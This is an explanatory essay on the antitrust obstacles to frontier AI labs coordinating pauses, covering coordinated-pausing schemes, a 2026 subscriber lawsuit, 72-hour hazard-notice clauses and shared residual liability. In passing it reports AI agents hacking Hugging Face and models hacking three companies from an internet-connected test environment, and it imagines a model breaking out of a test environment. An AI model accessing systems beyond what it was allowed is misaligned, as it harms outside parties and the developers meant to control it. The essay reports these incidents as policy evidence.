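If one developer is ordered to stop or chooses to slow down, a less careful one may take the lead. In a 2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic warned that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by the antitrust scholar Nicholas Felstead, describes a 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called on all AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. Some may also have thought a pause unnecessary.

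How much law is needed depends on what the developers want. If each would slow down provided the others did, they mainly need proof that the others have slowed. Anthropic described its own position this way. But if each would rather keep going while the others pause, someone also has to penalize cheating. A 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, which Felstead quotes, describes this second situation, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company believes it would benefit from defecting.

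Some AI developers have slowed their work despite competition. OpenAI paused one kind of training and slowed other work after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note from the law firm Holland & Knight. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both companies were among the leading developers, and a short delay sets a company back much less than an indefinite pause.

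Amodei set out a broader plan in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted companies to admit independent evaluators first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and the last step would be some coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed the idea. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies might withhold new capabilities from the public.

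### From sharing information to helping a rival

The least demanding form of cooperation is telling other developers about accidents, near misses and safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Forum has published very little about how it works. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate work on security flaws that AI discovers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

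Joint testing requires more trust. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. They might equally have wanted to hide their next products from a rival. Either way, they did not test before release, when testing is most useful because the developer can still fix problems before the public uses the model.

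A joint pause is more demanding because each company gives up sales and research time. OpenAI's charter goes further still, committing the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "close". OpenAI would decide whether a rival met both conditions, and the charter gives the rival no obvious way to challenge that decision.

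All these arrangements are voluntary. None of the main federal bills contains a general duty for AI developers to cooperate with each other on safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would make developers publish information, write risk plans, report incidents and accept independent review. A developer could do all of that without speaking to another developer. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary incident reporting system.

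### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
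4. During the pause, researchers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet certain safety thresholds.

Suppose one company's model fails a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. A rival with a model of about the same size, trained on different data, must then decide whether its own model is "similar". It could lose months of work if it says yes, so it has a strong reason to say no. The scheme also affects developers unequally. A company far behind loses little by failing a test and gains a chance to catch up while the leader waits, but the leader has a reason to test less thoroughly. Someone other than the developers probably needs to choose the tests and decide which models a failure covers.

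Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what obliges a developer to pause.

| Version | Source of the obligation | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | None, apart from public pressure | Low, because the developers have agreed to nothing |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but still real |
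| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None for pauses that the law requires |

The mutual auditor is a compromise in which each developer promises the auditor, rather than its rivals, that it will pause if any developer's model fails. One company's failure would still stop another's work, so Felstead thinks a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement among the rivals. He considers this version more defensible if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests.

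Auditors' independence may be hard to secure. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An auditor that depended on one developer for that much income would be a poor choice to decide when that developer's rivals must stop.

### Why agreeing to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. These normally include price fixing and agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could also be condemned per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and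 releasing products.

A well-designed pause makes the legal problem worse because the features developers need to trust each other are also evidence of an agreement and its terms. These features are firm commitments, notices when a model fails, inspections and consequences for cheating. Developers could reduce the evidence by keeping the arrangement vague, but then nobody could tell whether a company had broken it.

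Safety may not be a defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could try to distinguish the case, since the engineers banned bidding on every job, dangerous or not, whereas a pause would follow a failed test. Felstead accepts that a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

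The law gives other kinds of cooperation more protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government can limit the damages they owe to the actual loss. Joint safety tests would probably qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses with specific safety triggers, a time limit and outside review. In a 2014 policy statement, the antitrust agencies reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement may not cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

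The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible replacements, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. New guidelines would help, but they wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

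Felstead thinks most safety cooperation short of a pause would survive an antitrust challenge, but that uncertainty about the law still deters companies from cooperating. If he is right, a developer has good reason to hesitate over antitrust law before signing a pause agreement, but the law is a fairly weak excuse for not warning a rival about a security flaw.

#### What a statutory command would change

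If Congress required developers to stop work when a model crossed a stated threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but in June 2026 saw no sign that Congress was about to adopt it.

A regulator's command would also make much of the cooperation among developers unnecessary. The regulator could receive the test results, decide which models were similar and order every affected developer to stop. Each company would then have a separate duty to obey and could not blame another for its own breach. Developers would still have to give the regulator honest results, and the regulator would need enough expertise to judge them.

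### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Amodei knew his plan raised antitrust questions, so in his September essay he asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

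Their disagreement was smaller than it seems, because the risk depends on what the companies discuss. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown. Amodei's plan included limits on the rate of progress, and the case for a waiver is much stronger for such limits.

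The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared the companies' requests to "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, however, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

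On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, to slow down, and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

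The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. Executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and Musk said that research would probably continue at the same speed. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more, because it shows that three of the companies were already talking in private. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the talks produced an agreement to slow down.

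The case has so far produced a procedural ruling, which doesn't settle whether anyone broke antitrust law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

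Developers can also be sued for developing AI too fast. On 12 November, several nonprofit groups sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

#### What antitrust experts think

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection from antitrust law. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

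One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that agencies and courts should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, because that would encourage companies to justify themselves by citing any other worthy cause. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

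The experts include former senior enforcers from both antitrust agencies, so their views deserve some weight, although the Chamber didn't attach names to their answers. The Chamber asked them about permission to cooperate, not about a legal duty. Opposing an exemption for private agreements is consistent with supporting a statute that orders every developer to stop at the same threshold.

US Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would allow developers to share warnings without requiring them to, and is narrower than permission to slow down AI development. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual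 defence bill earlier in the year, but it was not yet law in September.

### Two sample clauses

Imagine that Congress decides to require cooperation. It could enact a general clause:

> Developers shall cooperate to reduce catastrophic risk.

Or it could enact a much narrower one:

> A frontier developer that has reasonable grounds to believe a listed hazard has occurred must, within 72 hours, notify the regulator and every other developer on its register. The notice must state what happened, what kinds of system are at risk and what the developer has done in response.

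The list could begin with two hazards: someone has copied a model's weights without permission, or a model has entered a computer system its developer had not authorised it to use.

| | General clause | 72-hour clause |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A developer did not cooperate enough, by a standard that the clause doesn't supply | A listed hazard occurred and no proper notice arrived in time |
| Proof | Correspondence between several companies, and a judgement about which of them was unreasonable | Records of when the developer had reasonable grounds, and the notice itself |
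| Sanction | A fine that is hard to justify, or an order that repeats the clause | A fine that grows with each day of delay, and a heavier one for concealment |

A developer could claim to comply with the general clause just by attending meetings. If the companies failed to reach a joint plan, the regulator would also have trouble attributing the failure to any one of them, as happens with cooperation duties in other fields.

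The clause might not protect developers from antitrust liability, even if they cooperated to comply with it. American courts are reluctant to conclude that a new statute has implicitly overridden antitrust law, and "cooperate" doesn't clearly include agreeing to stop releasing products. A court could read the clause as requiring only cooperation that was already lawful. Developers could then be penalized for cooperating too little, or owe triple damages if their cooperation violated antitrust law, without a clear way to tell which cooperation was required and which was illegal.

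The general clause has the advantage of covering hazards that nobody thought to list. A legislature could keep that advantage by letting the regulator issue directions under the clause, such as an order to two named companies to test each other's models by a certain date. A developer that ignored the direction would clearly be in breach. The regulator would be specifying most of what the statute had left open, as a safety inspector does with an improvement notice.

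#### Applying the narrow clause

The Hugging Face attack shows how the 72-hour clause might work. According to Lau and colleagues, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. If OpenAI had reasonable grounds to suspect its own agents by 16 July, it would have had to send notices by 19 July. If its staff first made the connection on 20 July, an announcement the next day would have met the deadline. The regulator would need OpenAI's logs and internal messages to establish when the company first had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

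Rival developers had good reason to want the warning. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two leading developers had therefore lost track of what their models could reach during tests. A regulator that received both reports could have noticed that they described the same problem, but only the developers could have checked their other test environments that day.

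A similar proposal is before Congress, except that the notice would go to a customer. S. 5601, which senators introduced in September, would require large AI suppliers to the Defense Department to tell the department within 72 hours about anything that presents an acute national security risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, the bill would cover suppliers that have or are seeking contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. They would also have to recertify information about their security every 90 days. The deadline for notice is clear, but a supplier could dispute whether a risk was "acute". New York's 72-hour reports go to the state, not to other developers.

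The narrow clause also has weaknesses. It would reward developers for not looking for reportable events, so the law would also need to require monitoring. A cautious developer might report so many trivial events that rivals stopped reading the reports. Even perfect compliance wouldn't make anyone slow down. It would give other developers the information they needed to protect themselves, which is a much smaller aim than reducing catastrophic risk.

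### Trade secrets and collusion

A developer can usually say that a thief copied its model without explaining how it built the model. Other warnings would reveal more. If a developer reports that an unreleased model broke out of a test environment, rivals learn that the model exists and something about what it can do. If the hazard is a new way to bypass safeguards, the details could also help an attacker.

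The regulator could receive the full notice and send other developers a shorter version. This would protect secrets better, but it would take longer, and an overworked official might remove a detail that a rival needed. Foreign companies on the register would create another problem, because technical information about a model might be subject to export controls. Holland & Knight lists export controls among the legal risks for companies considering a joint slowdown.

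Critics of Amodei's plan worry more about collusion. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create an AI cartel and burden new companies with rules that only large ones can afford. Amodei says in the same article that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. This is only a partial answer, since a rule that covers every company can still favour incumbents.

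The objection is much stronger against a pause than against a hazard notice. Developers that agree when to stop and restart are close to agreeing when to release products, which is what a cartel would want. A notice that a model has been stolen contains no information about prices or launch dates. A legislature could further reduce the risk of collusion by banning commercial plans from notices and requiring that copies be kept for the antitrust agencies.

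### Foreign developers and verification

An American statute can apply to a Chinese company that sells its models in the United States, but would be hard to apply to one that only trains them in China. Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause include agreement between well-resourced developers in several countries. The early political response was discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

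*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of a race between two players. The outcome depends partly on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains and how bad it would be to lose control. In one version, both players would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. This second race ends if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. If the model is roughly right, sharing evidence about accidents with foreign developers could do more for a future pause than American lawmakers might expect. The model is simple, though, and real governments have other reasons to race.

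A pause also needs a way to check that everyone has stopped. The same article compares this with checking compliance with nuclear treaties. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance, and a later American–Soviet agreement limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions.

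Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, which is probably the best argument for putting them there before anyone attempts a pause. They would have to see every large training run, including any on rented computers. That access is realistic for a few American companies that have invited evaluators in. It would be much harder in a country whose government suspected them of spying.

A hazard notice is easier to check because it concerns an event that leaves traces. The victim of a hack may report it, a stolen model may appear online, or an employee may tell the regulator, so a developer can't be sure of keeping a theft hidden.

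### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

A legislature could give developers a financial reason to cooperate instead of ordering them to. Ben Gil Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes "shared residual liability". If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares.

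Suppose company A causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay only $300 billion. Companies B, C and D would owe the remaining $700 billion. If a formula set their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%, B would pay $350 billion, C $210 billion and D $140 billion. All three would therefore have a reason to care how A tests its models.

Friedman borrows the idea from American insurance, where, if an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its customers. He expects developers to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety technology or forming a mutual insurer, as many large law firms have done even though they compete for clients. The law wouldn't have to define cooperation, and no one would have to prove that a developer had failed to cooperate. The law would also leave the method to the companies, which usually know more about their technology than a regulator does.

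The incentive may be weaker than it looks. For example, a monitoring programme that cost $2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of A's catastrophe by 1 in 250 would save the three rivals an average of $2.8 billion a year, more than it cost. But B's share of the saving would be only $1.4 billion, so B wouldn't pay for the programme alone. The incentive to cooperate would therefore lead to this programme only if the companies already cooperated enough to share its cost.

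Because the statute wouldn't command any particular agreement, a deal between B, C and D to make A slow down could still be an illegal restraint of trade under antitrust law. The statute would also give the three companies a respectable reason to act together against a competitor. A legislature that adopted the scheme would probably have to say which agreements it permitted.

Fairness is another difficulty. Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect size. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and spending more on safety wouldn't reduce a company's share. A better formula would include the quality of a company's safeguards, which regulators don't yet know how to score reliably.

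The scheme might also discourage honesty after an accident. At present, A's rivals would have little to lose if investigators blamed A's model. Under shared liability, they would all save money if investigators blamed something else, and these companies employ many of the experts a court would want to hear from.

Finally, the group might be unable to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and he thinks AI could help someone release a worse virus. No group of AI companies could cover that, so any damage beyond what the group could pay would again fall on the victims and would not affect the companies' decisions. Friedman accepts that the scheme would not eliminate catastrophic risk or solve every coordination failure. He designed it to work alongside other rules, and it would probably need at least a duty to share hazard information, since a company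 can't monitor a rival that tells it nothing.
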